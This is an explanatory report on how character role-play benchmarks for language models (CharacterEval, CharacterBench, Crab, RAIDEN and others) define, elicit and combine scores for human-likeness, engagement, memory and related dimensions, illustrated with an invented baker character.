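# Dialogue benchmarks for character role-play: how human-likeness, engagement and memory are scored and combined

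## What a character role-play benchmark is

A character role-play benchmark tests how well a language model plays a character in conversation. The model receives a written description of the character and answers a user's messages the way that character would. Raters then grade the answers on several qualities, and the benchmark's makers usually combine the grades into one score per model so that they can rank the models.

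People role-play with language models mostly for fun and for company. On Character.AI, one of the best-known services, users write or pick a character to chat with, such as a figure from a game or novel, a historical philosopher, a friend, a boyfriend or a therapist. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026) list game characters, virtual presenters, tutoring and companionship among the uses in their survey, *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*. In *CharacterEval*, Tu, Fan and colleagues (2024) say the purpose is emotional value rather than productivity, which is a fair reason not to test these systems like coding assistants.

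Character.AI's chief executive, Colin M. Adams, told a US bankruptcy court in a sworn declaration of 13 October 2026 that the service had about 12 million monthly active users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Adams did not state whether those figures predate the company's removal of under-18s from open-ended chats, so current usage may be different. The service looks likely to survive because a buyer has won the auction for it and intends to keep it running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), though the court still has to approve the sale at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

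### One character, from profile to score

A *character profile* is the text that describes whom the model should play. The profile of Dorota, an invented character, is a few lines long. She is 61, bakes through the night at a kiosk in Gdańsk railway station, distrusts doctors, speaks in short sentences and calls everyone "kid".

A user chatting with Dorota mentioned early on that their sister has a walnut allergy. The conversation so far is the *context*. Now the user asks what to take to the sister's house on Sunday, and the model has to answer as Dorota.

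Suppose three models answer. The first recommends the walnut roll: "Nobody ever complained about the walnut roll, kid." The second gives a polite numbered list of five nut-free desserts and a reminder to check the labels. The third replies: "Poppy seed, kid. Not the walnut, unless you want to spend Sunday with doctors."

A rater grades each reply from 1 to 5 on three *dimensions*, a dimension being one quality on which a reply or a conversation gets a grade. *Human-likeness* is how far the character's talk reads like a person's and not a machine's. *Engagement* is how far the character holds the user's interest. *Memory consistency* is whether the reply agrees with facts and events from earlier in the conversation. The grades might come out like this:

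| Reply | Human-likeness | Engagement | Memory consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walnut roll | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Numbered list | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Poppy seed | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |

The last column is the simplest form of *overall score*. Benchmark makers also weight the dimensions or ask raters for a single overall grade. The walnut roll and the numbered list tie at 3.0 with opposite faults: the walnut roll reply sounds like a real baker but forgets something important, while the list remembers it but doesn't sound like anyone in particular. Real benchmarks grade more than these three dimensions, and the list would also lose marks for dropping Dorota's way of speaking. They also average scores over many characters and hundreds or thousands of replies.

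### The task in symbols

Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *CHARACTERBENCH*, which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025, write the task down formally. Let *P* be the profile, *u* a message from the user and *y* a reply from the character. The context before the *n*-th message is

*C* = [*u*₁, *y*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁]

and the reply is

*y*ₙ = LLM(*P*, [*C* ⊕ *u*ₙ])

where LLM is the language model and ⊕ means joining end to end. So the model receives the profile, the conversation and the newest message, and its output is the reply. Raters grade *y*ₙ and nothing else. If every model gets the same *P*, *C* and *u*ₙ, any difference in grades comes from the reply (or from the raters). In a live conversation that no longer holds, because the earlier replies in *C* are the model's own and one that starts badly has to carry on from its own bad start.

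CharacterEval uses slightly different notation, *r*ₙ = RPCA(*C*ₙ, *P*), where RPCA stands for role-playing conversational agent and *C*ₙ already includes the newest message. The task is the same, except that the reply *r*ₙ contains both the words the character speaks and a description in brackets of what the character does, such as a gesture or a tone of voice. For example, Dorota might wipe the flour off her hands before she answers, and raters can grade that action too.

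Neither formula contains a right answer, as the key to a mathematics benchmark does. Dorota could just as well have suggested cheesecake, or ignored the cake and asked why the sister never visits. Researchers have tried scoring replies by counting how many words they share with one that a human wrote. That works for translation and question answering, but See, Roller and colleagues (2019) report in *What makes a good conversation?* that earlier studies found little or no correlation between such counts and human judgments of dialogue. They attribute this to the open-endedness of conversation. Some replies are still wrong, and the walnut roll is wrong on any reading. This makes memory the easiest dimension to check, while engagement depends largely on the reader.

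### From chit-chat to characters

Researchers began grading several qualities at once before role-play benchmarks existed, in work on chit-chat, which is conversation with no task to complete.

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, collected Persona-Chat, a set of 10,907 conversations between pairs of paid online workers. Each worker played a character described in about five sentences, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming, and the two tried to get to know each other. To test a model, the researchers paired it with a worker who wasn't told that the partner was a model. Afterwards the worker graded the model's fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5, and guessed which of two profiles it had been playing. Their example of inconsistency was a speaker who says they have a dog and later says they have no pets.

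They also ran an automatic test, in which the model had to pick the human's actual next line out of twenty candidates. Giving their strongest type of model a profile raised its success rate from 35% to 51%, and workers identified the profile 81% of the time, up from 59%. Consistency rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.44, but engagingness fell from 3.88 to 3.50. With 100 conversations per model and grades that vary by about a point, the fall is weak evidence that profiles make conversation less engaging. But the gain on the automatic test did not come with more engaging conversation.

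A public contest on the same data followed. According to *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019), its organisers named winners on the automatic measures but reserved the grand prize for the system that did best with human judges. The judges answered one question about quality, which was how much they had enjoyed the conversation.

See and colleagues split that question into eight, including fluency, listening, avoiding repetition, humanness and engagingness, and had more than 100 workers grade each of 28 versions of a chatbot after six-turn conversations. The best versions scored close to humans on engagingness but far below them on humanness. The most engaging version asked a question in about 66% of its replies, compared with about 29% in the data set's human conversations. So people could enjoy a chatbot that didn't talk like a person, and a grade for one quality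 could not replace a grade for the other. The workers were doing an artificial get-acquainted task, where questions are unusually welcome, so the exact percentages probably do not transfer to a long conversation with Dorota.

Google's researchers went the other way and asked less. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, had workers answer two yes-or-no questions about each reply: does it make sense here, and is it specific to this conversation? "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis" but would fit almost anywhere, so it fails on specificity. The overall score is the average of the two percentages. To show why they needed the second question, they built a dummy that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok":

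| System | Makes sense | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT, a real neural chatbot | 62% | 39% | 51% |

On the first question alone, the dummy wins. On the average of both, Google's own chatbot, Meena, scored 79% and people scored 86%.

They had tried further questions in pilot studies but dropped them, because they added no information and the more subjective ones lowered *inter-annotator agreement*, which is how often different raters give the same item the same grade, beyond what chance would produce. Even on the two plain questions they kept, the workers agreed only 76% and 66% of the time before any correction for chance. Every benchmark since has faced the same trade-off, because a longer list of dimensions catches more kinds of failure but will include some on which raters disagree.

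Meena had no character to play, and the Persona-Chat profiles were thin. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CharacterGLM*, a Chinese project to build models for role-play, thickened the profile into attributes (identity, interests, views, experiences, achievements, relationships) and behaviours (catchphrases, dialect, a gentle or cold manner). They judged replies mainly on consistency with that profile, human-likeness and engagement, and added fluency and coherence, safety and factual correctness. Ten annotators each created two characters, talked to every model for at least 20 turns, and then graded it from 1 to 5 on each dimension. They also gave an overall grade directly, so the overall score here is a judgment and not a calculation. Four of the models came out as follows:

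| Model | Consistency | Human-likeness | Engagement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM-66B | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.23 | 4.21 |
| GPT-4 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 4.15 |
| MiniMax | 4.18 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 4.10 |
| Claude-2 | 3.35 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 3.00 |

CharacterGLM-66B's first place in this table is somewhat doubtful, because its developers ran the test and its lead of 0.06 over GPT-4 rests on about 20 conversations per model. The same project also ran a *pairwise comparison*, in which annotators choose the better of two replies instead of grading each. CharacterGLM-66B won 44% of the turns against GPT-4, tied 11% and lost 45%, so the two were about even. The models do seem to have different strengths, with GPT-4 keeping closer to the written character and CharacterGLM sounding more like a person.

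The annotators also marked faults in each reply. Contradictions of the conversation, the profile or the reply itself appeared in at most 6.3% of any model's replies, and in far fewer for most models, so a rater will rarely see a memory failure in free conversation. CharacterBench calls such dimensions *sparse* because they show only in some replies, whereas human-likeness is *dense* because it shows in every one.

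CharacterGLM's test was also hard to reuse, because every new model needed a fresh round of people willing to chat with it for 20 turns. Tu and colleagues instead fixed 1,785 conversations in advance, with 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts, so that any model could answer the same contexts. Twelve annotators graded the replies on a dozen metrics, and Tu and colleagues used the grades to train a *judge model*, a language model that rates replies in place of people.

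CharacterBench is larger, with 22,859 graded replies and 3,956 characters. Zhou and colleagues handled the sparse dimensions by writing messages designed to elicit the behaviour being scored, as Dorota's user did by asking about the sister. Some of their conversations came from pairs of language models, one playing the character and the other a *simulated user*. Both groups tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the rankings are long out of date, but the procedures do not depend on them.

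### Who uses the scores

Researchers use the scores to compare models and find where they fail, and the separate dimensions are more useful for this than the total. A company choosing a model for a product needs a ranking that fits its use. In a pairwise test, CharacterGLM-66B beat GPT-4 in love scenes, winning 55% of turns to GPT-4's 40%, but lost in interviews, 35% to 43%. The developers of a companion app and a museum guide could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same data. Engagement also affects revenue, because people who stay longer see more advertisements. Advertising brought in about $2.5 million of Character.AI's $5.3 million revenue in August 2026, according to Rijo's account of the court filing.

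Developers also train on the scores. Zhou and colleagues used theirs for direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of replies and shifts it towards the preferred one. The choice of dimension then affects how the character behaves with users. See and colleagues tested a chatbot that put a question in 99.5% of its replies. Only 11.9% of workers judged that it asked too many, but it scored lower on engagingness than the versions that asked less often. A developer who trained only on whether workers thought the chatbot asked too many questions could end up with a Dorota who asks them constantly.

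## Choosing the dimensions

The choice of dimensions can decide which model ranks first. CharacterEval and CharacterBench both report thirteen results per model, but the matching number is a coincidence, since they divide role-play differently.

### The two lists

Tu and colleagues sort CharacterEval's thirteen "metrics" into four "dimensions", but in this report "dimension" still means one graded quality.

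| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Conversational ability | Fluency (grammatical and readable); coherency (stays on the topic); consistency (does not contradict the character's own earlier replies) |
| Character consistency | Knowledge exposure (shows some knowledge at all); knowledge accuracy (that knowledge fits the character); knowledge hallucination (does not answer from knowledge the character would lack); persona behaviour (the bracketed actions fit the character); persona utterance (so does the way of speaking) |
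| Role-playing attractiveness | Human-likeness (does not sound robotic); communication skills (tact and emotional intelligence); expression diversity (varied words and actions); empathy (warmth towards the user) |
| Personality back-testing | Match between the model's in-character answers to a personality questionnaire and the character's recorded type |

CharacterBench has eleven dimensions, which Zhou and colleagues sort into six "aspects":

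| Aspect | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Memory | Memory consistency (agrees with facts and events from the conversation) |
| Knowledge | Fact accuracy (gets facts about the character right); boundary consistency (knows only what someone in the character's world would know) |
| Persona | Attribute consistency (identity and views match the profile); behaviour consistency (personality and manner of speaking match it) |
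| Emotion | Emotional self-regulation (recognises and manages the character's own feelings); empathetic responsiveness (recognises and soothes the user's) |
| Morality | Morality stability (stays decent when the user sends toxic messages); morality robustness (stays decent when the profile is toxic) |
| Believability | Human-likeness (talks naturally); engagement (holds the user's interest and builds an emotional connection) |

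The results have thirteen columns because attribute consistency and behaviour consistency each appear twice, once for "bot" questions, which language models wrote, and once for "human" questions. The two attribute columns differ only in the source of the questions, but the human version of behaviour consistency is a different task. The researchers remove the character's manner from the profile, insert one of 130 hand-written behaviour descriptions at random, and use the next ordinary user message in the conversation as the question. Dorota, who is gruff, might become shy and flowery, and the model has to play her that way.

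That tests whether a developer can steer a character, which is not quite the same as whether the model stays in character. Zhou and colleagues report that annotators gave the lowest grade to 46% of replies in the human version and to under 10% in the bot version. Part of the gap comes from the scales, since the lowest grade means "almost no trace of the behaviour" in the human version and "conflicts with it" in the bot version. Even so, I would treat the two versions as measuring different dimensions under the same name.

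### Where the lists differ

CharacterEval's only memory-related dimension is consistency, which covers whether the character contradicts its own earlier replies. It doesn't cover the sister's walnut allergy, because the user mentioned the allergy and Dorota didn't. CharacterBench defines memory consistency over the whole conversation, but Zhou and colleagues generated the memory questions with a prompt for facts from the character's own lines, so a test built that way would include Dorota's kiosk and leave out the sister. The dimension in either benchmark that comes closest to remembering the user is empathetic responsiveness, where the character has to say what the user felt in an earlier scene. This is a serious gap for companion apps, whose users presumably want the character to remember them.

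Only CharacterBench has a dimension called engagement. CharacterEval spreads engagement across the four dimensions in its "attractiveness" group, one of which is human-likeness. CharacterBench scores human-likeness separately from engagement, which seems safer because See and colleagues found that people could enjoy chatbots that did not talk like people.

The two benchmarks also check knowledge against different sources. Knowledge accuracy in CharacterEval is checked against the profile the model has just read. Fact accuracy, from Zhou and colleagues, tests what the model already knows about celebrities. They gave the model a brief profile that left out the encyclopaedia facts, then asked about those facts. Only 105 characters qualified, and an invented character like Dorota never could. In Chinese, the eighteen models averaged about 2.6 out of 5 on fact accuracy, the lowest of the thirteen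 columns.

Only CharacterBench scores morality, and only CharacterEval scores expression diversity. Both scores can fall when a model plays its character faithfully. A model that plays a cruel character cruelly gains on behaviour consistency but loses on morality robustness. A model playing Dorota, who speaks in short sentences, could lose marks on expression diversity for staying in character.

### Where the lists come from

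Tu and colleagues took fluency, coherency and consistency from earlier work on automatic dialogue scoring, and knowledge hallucination from research on models that invent facts. They justify the attractiveness group by arguing that people like tactful people, so they should also like tactful characters.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed existing benchmarks, including CharacterEval, and drew on psychology, citing Baddeley for memory, Anderson for knowledge, Jung for persona, Salovey and Mayer for emotion, and Kohlberg for morality. They took believability from the earlier CharacterGLM project. They then read 80 conversations between people and models and refined these six aspects into eleven dimensions.

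The theory seems to have supplied the headings more than the dimensions. The paper defines memory, after Baddeley, as acquiring, storing, retaining and retrieving information, yet the benchmark has a single memory dimension. Kohlberg described stages of moral development, but the benchmark's raters only mark a reply safe or unsafe. Reading real conversations is a better guide to what goes wrong, but a sample of 80 is small. A fault that occurs in one conversation in fifty has about a one-in-five chance of not appearing in it.

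The CharacterBench list has lasted all the same. *Character-R1* (2026), a paper on training role-playing models, still describes the benchmark in these terms.

### The personality test

CharacterEval's thirteenth dimension uses the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that sorts people into sixteen four-letter types. The model answers the questionnaire in character, and Tu and colleagues compare the result with the type a website lists for that character. They had types for 54 characters.

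The published scores run from 0.532 to 0.694. Each is a whole number divided by 216, which is 54 characters times four letters, so scoring is evidently by letter and not by complete type. Flipping a coin for each letter would score about 0.5, and the weakest model, with 115 letters correct, did little better. GPT-4, in first place, beat the role-play model BC-NPC-Turbo by three letters, a negligible difference.

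The personality test gives CharacterEval a dimension with an answer key, which needs no raters and does not depend on how well the model writes. GPT-3.5 came last in all three rated groups, and Tu and colleagues note that it tended to reply that it was only an AI assistant. It came fourth of fourteen on the personality test. The test therefore measures something the ratings miss, though this may be closer to knowing about a character than to playing one.

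Zhou and colleagues left out both MBTI and the Big Five, another standard personality model. They object that such tests need a very well-rounded profile for each character and a standardised setting with recognised reliability and validity. Dorota's few lines do not show whether she prefers planning or improvising. CharacterEval partly avoids the problem by using well-known characters, so it cannot cover the characters users make up.

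### Many narrow dimensions or a few broad ones

Scoring many dimensions helps diagnose a model's strengths and weaknesses, which an average can hide. In CharacterEval's attractiveness group, BC-NPC-Turbo averages 2.95 and GPT-4 averages 2.87, but BC-NPC-Turbo leads by 0.69 on human-likeness and GPT-4 leads by 0.54 on communication skills.

In *Crab*, a project that built role-play models and a benchmark to test them, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue against scoring many dimensions, with CharacterEval as their example. They argue that a short conversation can't give evidence on a dozen qualities, and that overlapping criteria aren't independent, so twelve grades carry less information than twelve independent ones would.

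The first complaint is only partly fair to CharacterEval, whose annotators graded each example on a subset of the dimensions. The second has some evidence behind it, because He and colleagues tried their own list on annotators over three trial rounds. In the first round, annotators struggled to tell a character's world knowledge from its role-specific knowledge, so the researchers merged them. In the second, the grades for empathy varied widely and much of the dialogue gave no occasion for it, so they dropped empathy as a separate metric. Six dimensions survived:

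- language fluency
- language relevance
- role language (the character's vocabulary, tone and actions)
- role knowledge
- emotional expression
- interactive engagement

These fall under basic dialogue ability, role consistency and attractiveness, which are close to CharacterEval's first three groups. The two teams agree about what matters but divide it into different numbers of dimensions.

The items on the shortened list are not independent, either. Across the fourteen models in Crab's main results, scores for role language and role knowledge have a correlation of about 0.94 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The definition of emotional expression also still includes empathy. Crab scores each item from 0 to 3 and gives a 1 both to dialogues that largely fail a criterion and to dialogues where it never comes up. Nearly every model scores low on emotional expression, and some of those low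 scores may mean only that nothing in the conversation called for emotion.

CharacterBench can keep empathy on its list, because its targeted questions give every graded reply an occasion for it.

### Overlap and the halo effect

Grades on two dimensions can rise and fall together because models that are good at one are also good at the other, because the definitions overlap, or because of the *halo effect*, in which one good impression leads a rater to raise every rating.

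A rater who likes Dorota's voice might give the walnut roll reply a 3 for memory instead of a 1. That would raise its average from 3.0 to 3.7 and rank it above the dull list, even though it could put the sister in hospital.

Psychologists have documented the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one trait influences the scores for others, in human raters since Thorndike in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore follows a common recommendation that judge models grade one criterion at a time. Judge models do show halo, but perhaps no more than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited twelve of them on essay grading. It compares residual correlations between traits because raw correlations are weak evidence of halo, since good writers tend to be good at several things. On one set of essays, the median residual correlation was 0.19 for the judges, against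 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. These figures come from essays and may not carry over to role-play.

CharacterEval has a case that looks like halo. When Tu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge its own role-play, the five character-consistency grades all fell between 4.90 and 4.92, so together they contain about as much information as one grade. Their own judge model gave GPT-4 between 2.25 and 2.87 on the same dimensions. GPT-4 also graded other models generously, and judge models tend to favour their own work, so halo is probably not the only cause of GPT-4's high, uniform grades for itself.

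*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) proposes CorrGap, a measure of whether a judge grades each dimension separately. It splits texts into those whose human grades are similar on every dimension and those whose grades differ widely, then checks how well the judge's grades correlate with the human ones in each group. A judge with only a general impression does well on the first group, because one impression fits every dimension, but badly on the second. The CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations, and it is near zero for a judge that grades each dimension separately.

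Across the eighteen models in CharacterBench, the Chinese scores for human-likeness and engagement correlate at about 0.92, while those for human-likeness and memory consistency correlate at only about 0.40. A halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a reply influences its scores on several dimensions, cannot fully explain the higher correlation, because annotators graded each reply on only one dimension. Part of the reason is in the grading instructions that Zhou and colleagues published. A reply that a person could have written, but that shows nothing of the character, gets at most 3 for human-likeness. For engagement, a reply can earn a 4 just by visibly reflecting the profile. The persona dimensions also measure fit with the profile, so this one quality affects the scores for human-likeness, engagement and persona.

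The choice of dimensions can change a ranking, for example between a hypothetical model A that is lively but forgetful and a model B that is a bit flat but remembers things.

| Dimension | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory consistency | 2 | 4 |
| Human-likeness | 4 | 3 |
| *Average of these two* | *3.0* | *3.5* |
| Engagement | 4 | 3 |
| Expression diversity | 4 | 3 |
| *Average of all four* | *3.5* | *3.25* |

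Model B wins when the models are scored on two dimensions and loses when they are scored on four. If raters are grading liveliness under three of the four names, the added dimensions provide no new information about either model and only raise liveliness from half of the score to three quarters. CharacterBench's thirteen-column average has a milder form of this imbalance, with four columns for persona and one for memory.

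Overlap does have a use. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the grades of several judge models, treats related dimensions as evidence about each other. Each item *j* has a set of hidden true qualities *θ*ⱼ, one per dimension, and the method assumes

*θ*ⱼ ~ N(0, *R*)

which is a bell curve in several dimensions, centred on zero, where the matrix *R* holds the correlation between each pair of dimensions. If human-likeness and engagement have a high entry in *R*, a grade on one shifts the estimate of the other. If every such entry is zero, each dimension stands alone. So correlated dimensions are fine for estimating qualities from few grades, and they cause trouble when someone averages them as though they were separate.

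### One name, several meanings

Overlap between dimensions is hard to spot when their names are used inconsistently. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers in which people had rated computer-generated text. They counted more than 200 terms for the qualities rated, and the same term could mean different things in different papers.

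Role-play benchmarks also define the same term differently. CharacterGLM uses "consistency" to mean agreement with the profile, while CharacterEval uses it to mean agreement with the character's own earlier replies. CharacterEval defines fluency as grammatical correctness.

Crab uses "fluency" in at least three senses. It first defines fluency as natural communication, independent of strict grammar or context. Its appendix then says that a grammatical sentence is not fluent if it doesn't fit the context or the character's personality. Later, the appendix criticizes ChatGPT for lowering a fluency grade when a character used the out-of-place word "algorithms", because the word was not a grammatical error. ChatGPT kept giving low fluency grades for the rest of that conversation, which does look like one bad impression affecting the later grades. But the first low grade was correct by the appendix's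 earlier definition.

### When a dimension earns its place

Designers can test a doubtful dimension against its nearest neighbour by writing replies that should score high on one and low on the other. For human-likeness and engagement, Dorota could say "Dunno, kid. Long night", which is human-like but dull, or give a numbered list of scandals about the station's regulars, which is gripping but mechanical. Several people then grade both replies on both dimensions. If the grades still rise and fall together, the two dimensions should probably be merged, as happened to Crab's two kinds of knowledge.

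If the grades differ, the next step is to check ordinary model replies to see whether the quality appears often enough to grade and whether raters agree on it. Crab's interactive engagement dimension looks unreliable on this test. RoleRM, the judge model that He and colleagues trained on human grades, had a rank correlation with human grades of 0.53 on role knowledge but only 0.14 on interactive engagement. The judge model may be the cause, but the low correlation is still a bad sign for the dimension.

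Finally, a benchmark's makers can recompute the ranking without a dimension. If the order stays the same and developers would have made the same decisions without it, the dimension only takes up annotators' time. Morality stability would come close to failing this test, because all eighteen CharacterBench models scored between 4.58 and 4.92 on it in Chinese. It still seems worth keeping, since one abusive reply can matter more to a user than many charming ones. It would work better as a minimum score that every model has to meet than as part of the average.

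## Getting the model to show the behaviour

Most replies in an open conversation reveal nothing about memory. If a user tells Dorota that it's cold tonight, her answer shows how she talks, but not whether the model still knows about the sister's allergy. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who tells a character, "You must have sacrificed a lot." The character replies that it was all worth it, which reveals one of the character's views but nothing else in the profile.

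If a reply doesn't call for memory, a rater grading it on memory can only skip it or give it a default grade, and default grades hide real differences between models. Suppose model A gets memory right in 90% of the replies that call for it and model B in 60%. Raters give a right reply a 5 and a wrong one a 1. If only one reply in twenty calls for memory and raters give all the others a 3, model A averages 3.08 and model B 3.02.

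| Replies graded | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that need memory | 4.60 | 3.40 | 1.20 |
| All of them | 3.08 | 3.02 | 0.06 |

If raters' grades also vary at random by about a point, a gap of 1.2 reaches twice its standard error after about 20 replies per model, and a gap of 0.06 does so after about 2,700.

Zhou and colleagues sort their aspects by how readily replies show them. They class memory, knowledge, persona and emotion as sparse, and morality and believability (human-likeness and engagement) as dense. In practice, morality behaves like a sparse aspect. Every reply is either decent or not, but nearly all replies to harmless messages are decent, so Zhou and colleagues still had to provoke the characters with toxic messages to test it.

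SocialBench, a role-play test, gets around sparsity by having the model choose among prewritten replies instead of conversing freely. Zhou and colleagues object that this oversimplifies the task, and it does leave out the model's own writing, which is the part users see. The other solutions still have the model write its replies, but change the conversation that leads up to them.

### Contexts from novels and scripts

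To build CharacterEval's 1,785 conversations, Tu and colleagues had GPT-4 extract dialogues from the novels and scripts. People then checked them, and the researchers wrote detailed character profiles with material from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia. The number of examples, meaning points at which a model has to reply, is 23,020 in the January 2024 preprint and 11,376 in the version published at the ACL conference.

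The model reads the scene up to a certain line and writes the character's next one. The "user" is usually another character in the story rather than a person chatting with the model. If Dorota came from a novel, for example, the model would write her reply to her estranged brother.

The stored contexts make the test easy to repeat, and researchers still use it. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CharacterEval and CharacterBench as widely used benchmarks and scores replies with their own judge models.

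But novelists write scenes to serve the plot, not to test memory, so sparsity remains. Tu and colleagues graded each example on only some of the dimensions, which saves effort but doesn't elicit the missing behaviour. The scenes are also short. Zhou and colleagues reused CharacterEval's test set in their own corpus, where its 4,563 dialogues average 3.16 turns, so a character has little to remember. A model may also have been trained on the novel, which helps it play these characters but not ones that users invent.

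### Questions written to a target

Zhou and colleagues began with a corpus of 13,162 conversations from four sources:

| Source | Characters | Conversations | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, one playing the character | 2,485 | 3,269 | 16.3 |
| A person talking to a model | 1,017 | 4,827 | 14.9 |
| Novels and scripts (CharacterEval) | 77 | 4,563 | 3.2 |
| Two models talking to each other | 500 | 503 | 19.0 |

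(The character counts add up to more than the benchmark's total of 3,956, presumably because some characters appear in more than one source.)

They then drew scripts from the corpus, each with a profile and at least five turns, and wrote a question for each script. In their notation, *T* is the target, which is the piece of information that the reply should touch on. For a sparse dimension the steps are

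*T* = *f*ₑ(*P*) or *f*ₑ(*C*)

*u*ₙ,ₜ = *f*_f(*f*_q(*P*, *C*, *T*))

where *f*ₑ extracts the target from the profile *P* or the context *C*, *f*_q writes a question about it, and *f*_f filters out questions that don't sound like the user or don't follow from the conversation. GPT-4 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, did much of the extracting and writing, and people did the rest. Both models and people did the filtering. The surviving question goes at the end of the context, and a model answers it.

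For memory, suppose Dorota said in the third turn that her nephew repaired the oven, and the target is that fact. A first draft of the question might be "State who repaired your oven", which the filter should reject because this user wouldn't phrase it so formally. "Wait, who was it that fixed your oven?" passes. The rater then checks the reply against the target, so "My nephew, kid. Badly" is correct and crediting a repairman is a memory error.

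For knowledge boundaries, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a character from 17th-century England who is asked about being familiar with computers. The question targets the character's historical setting, and a reply that begins "Of course, computers" fails. People wrote the knowledge-boundary questions, working from conversations in which the person playing the character had tagged the exchanges that touched on the limits of the character's knowledge.

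Questions for dense dimensions don't need a target. For human-likeness and engagement, the question is the user's next message in the original conversation. For morality, the researchers wrote 100 toxic messages in each of nine categories, such as insults and privacy, and used one to three of them in a row.

Seven models answered the questions and people graded the answers, producing the 22,859 rated samples, including 1,714 for memory and 1,472 for boundaries. Most of the samples went into training the judge model. The test set has 3,250, or 250 for each of the thirteen columns, and half of them involve characters absent from the judge's training data. GPT-4o translated everything from Chinese into English, so the English scores are based on translated conversations. Reviewers passed about 97% of the translations they sampled.

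The targets seem to help the judge model. When the researchers withheld them, its correlation with human grades on memory fell from 0.80 to 0.32 in Chinese, while its correlation on human-likeness, which has no target, barely changed.

Targeted questions probably overstate how good a character's memory will seem to a user. "Who fixed your oven?" makes it clear that there is a fact to look up, whereas "What should I take on Sunday?" requires the model to notice by itself that the allergy matters. A model could do well on the first kind of question and still recommend the walnut roll. GPT-4 and GLM-4 may also have had an advantage in the ranking because they helped to write the questions.

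### Conversations that annotators steer

In RAIDEN, another role-play benchmark, human annotators talk with the character and steer the conversation towards the quality under test. To test memory without saying so, an annotator could mention the allergy, chat about trains for five turns and then ask about Sunday.

RAIDEN has five dimensions: knowledge from the profile, knowledge that contradicts the profile, memory of the conversation, the limits of what the role would know, and moving the topic forward. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that these dimensions measure different skills. It compares models trained on CharacterEval data by several methods and tested on RAIDEN. VeriRole, which rewards a model for using checkable hints from the profile and the conversation, scored highest on profile knowledge and memory. AdvRole, which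 rewards more aspects of role-play, had the highest average. The untrained model scored 0.66 on memory but only 0.42 on moving the topic forward, a difference that an overall grade for "good conversation" would not show.

But a test on the scale of CharacterGLM's requires people to write at least 400 messages for every new model. Researchers can store the steered conversations and reuse them as fixed contexts for later models, but those models then continue from replies that another model wrote.

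### Simulated users

The cheaper option is to let a language model play the user. Benchmarks differ mainly in how far this simulated user reacts.

*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses user messages written in advance, which stay the same whatever the tested model replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote just over 8,000 of these messages in Chinese and English, for 80 characters, and inspectors replaced the poor ones. The tested model writes all of the character's replies.

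RMTBench comes close to the walnut test. In one example, a user planning an August trip is choosing between Finland, Australia and Egypt. The user also dislikes heat and had a bad time in Melbourne, and later asks where to go. The model has to combine these facts and suggest Finland. To make sure such questions can be answered, Xiang and colleagues checked that another model, Qwen2.5-72B, could infer the preference from the user's messages alone. A model that fails has therefore missed a preference that could be inferred, though the check also removes any question too hard for Qwen. For longer tests, the researchers spliced four blocks of messages into conversations of about 20 rounds. This is a reasonable way to add length, but the topic can jump in ways it may not in real conversations.

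The simulated user in Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DMT-RoleBench*, does react. Each of the 996 starting points has a role, a topic and one of seven intents, such as testing personality or the limits of the role's knowledge. The tested model answers an opening message, and then the process repeats:

1. A model derives a narrower topic and intent for the next round from the conversation so far.
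2. A strong model, such as GPT-4o, writes the user's next message to suit them.
3. A quality check sends back poor messages.
4. The tested model replies.
5. The conversation ends when it reaches the maximum length or has served its purpose.

Yuan and colleagues liken this to an interview. The topic and intent are meant to keep the two models from drifting off course. When Zhou and colleagues paired models to build their own corpus, the conversations were monotonous, often ended within ten turns and strayed from the profiles. They had to stop each conversation, keep the last five turns, summarise the rest and prompt the models to continue.

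DMT-RoleBench also deals with sparsity at the grading stage, by grading each role only on the dimensions that suit it. It grades a virtual girlfriend on empathy but not knowledge exposure, and a film character on knowledge exposure but not empathy. This looks like a good compromise between grading empathy for every role and dropping it as a separate dimension, as Crab did.

Others have automated more of the process. PingPong, an earlier benchmark that *TRACE Bench* (2026) cites, uses one model to emulate the user and several to grade. *CPO* (2025), a method for training role-play models, comes with a test called CharacterArena, which runs 50 simulated conversations of 15 turns for each pair of models and compares the results. *FURINA* (2025) uses several cooperating models to build whole benchmarks to order, including the characters, conversations and dimensions.

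### Role-Play Bench

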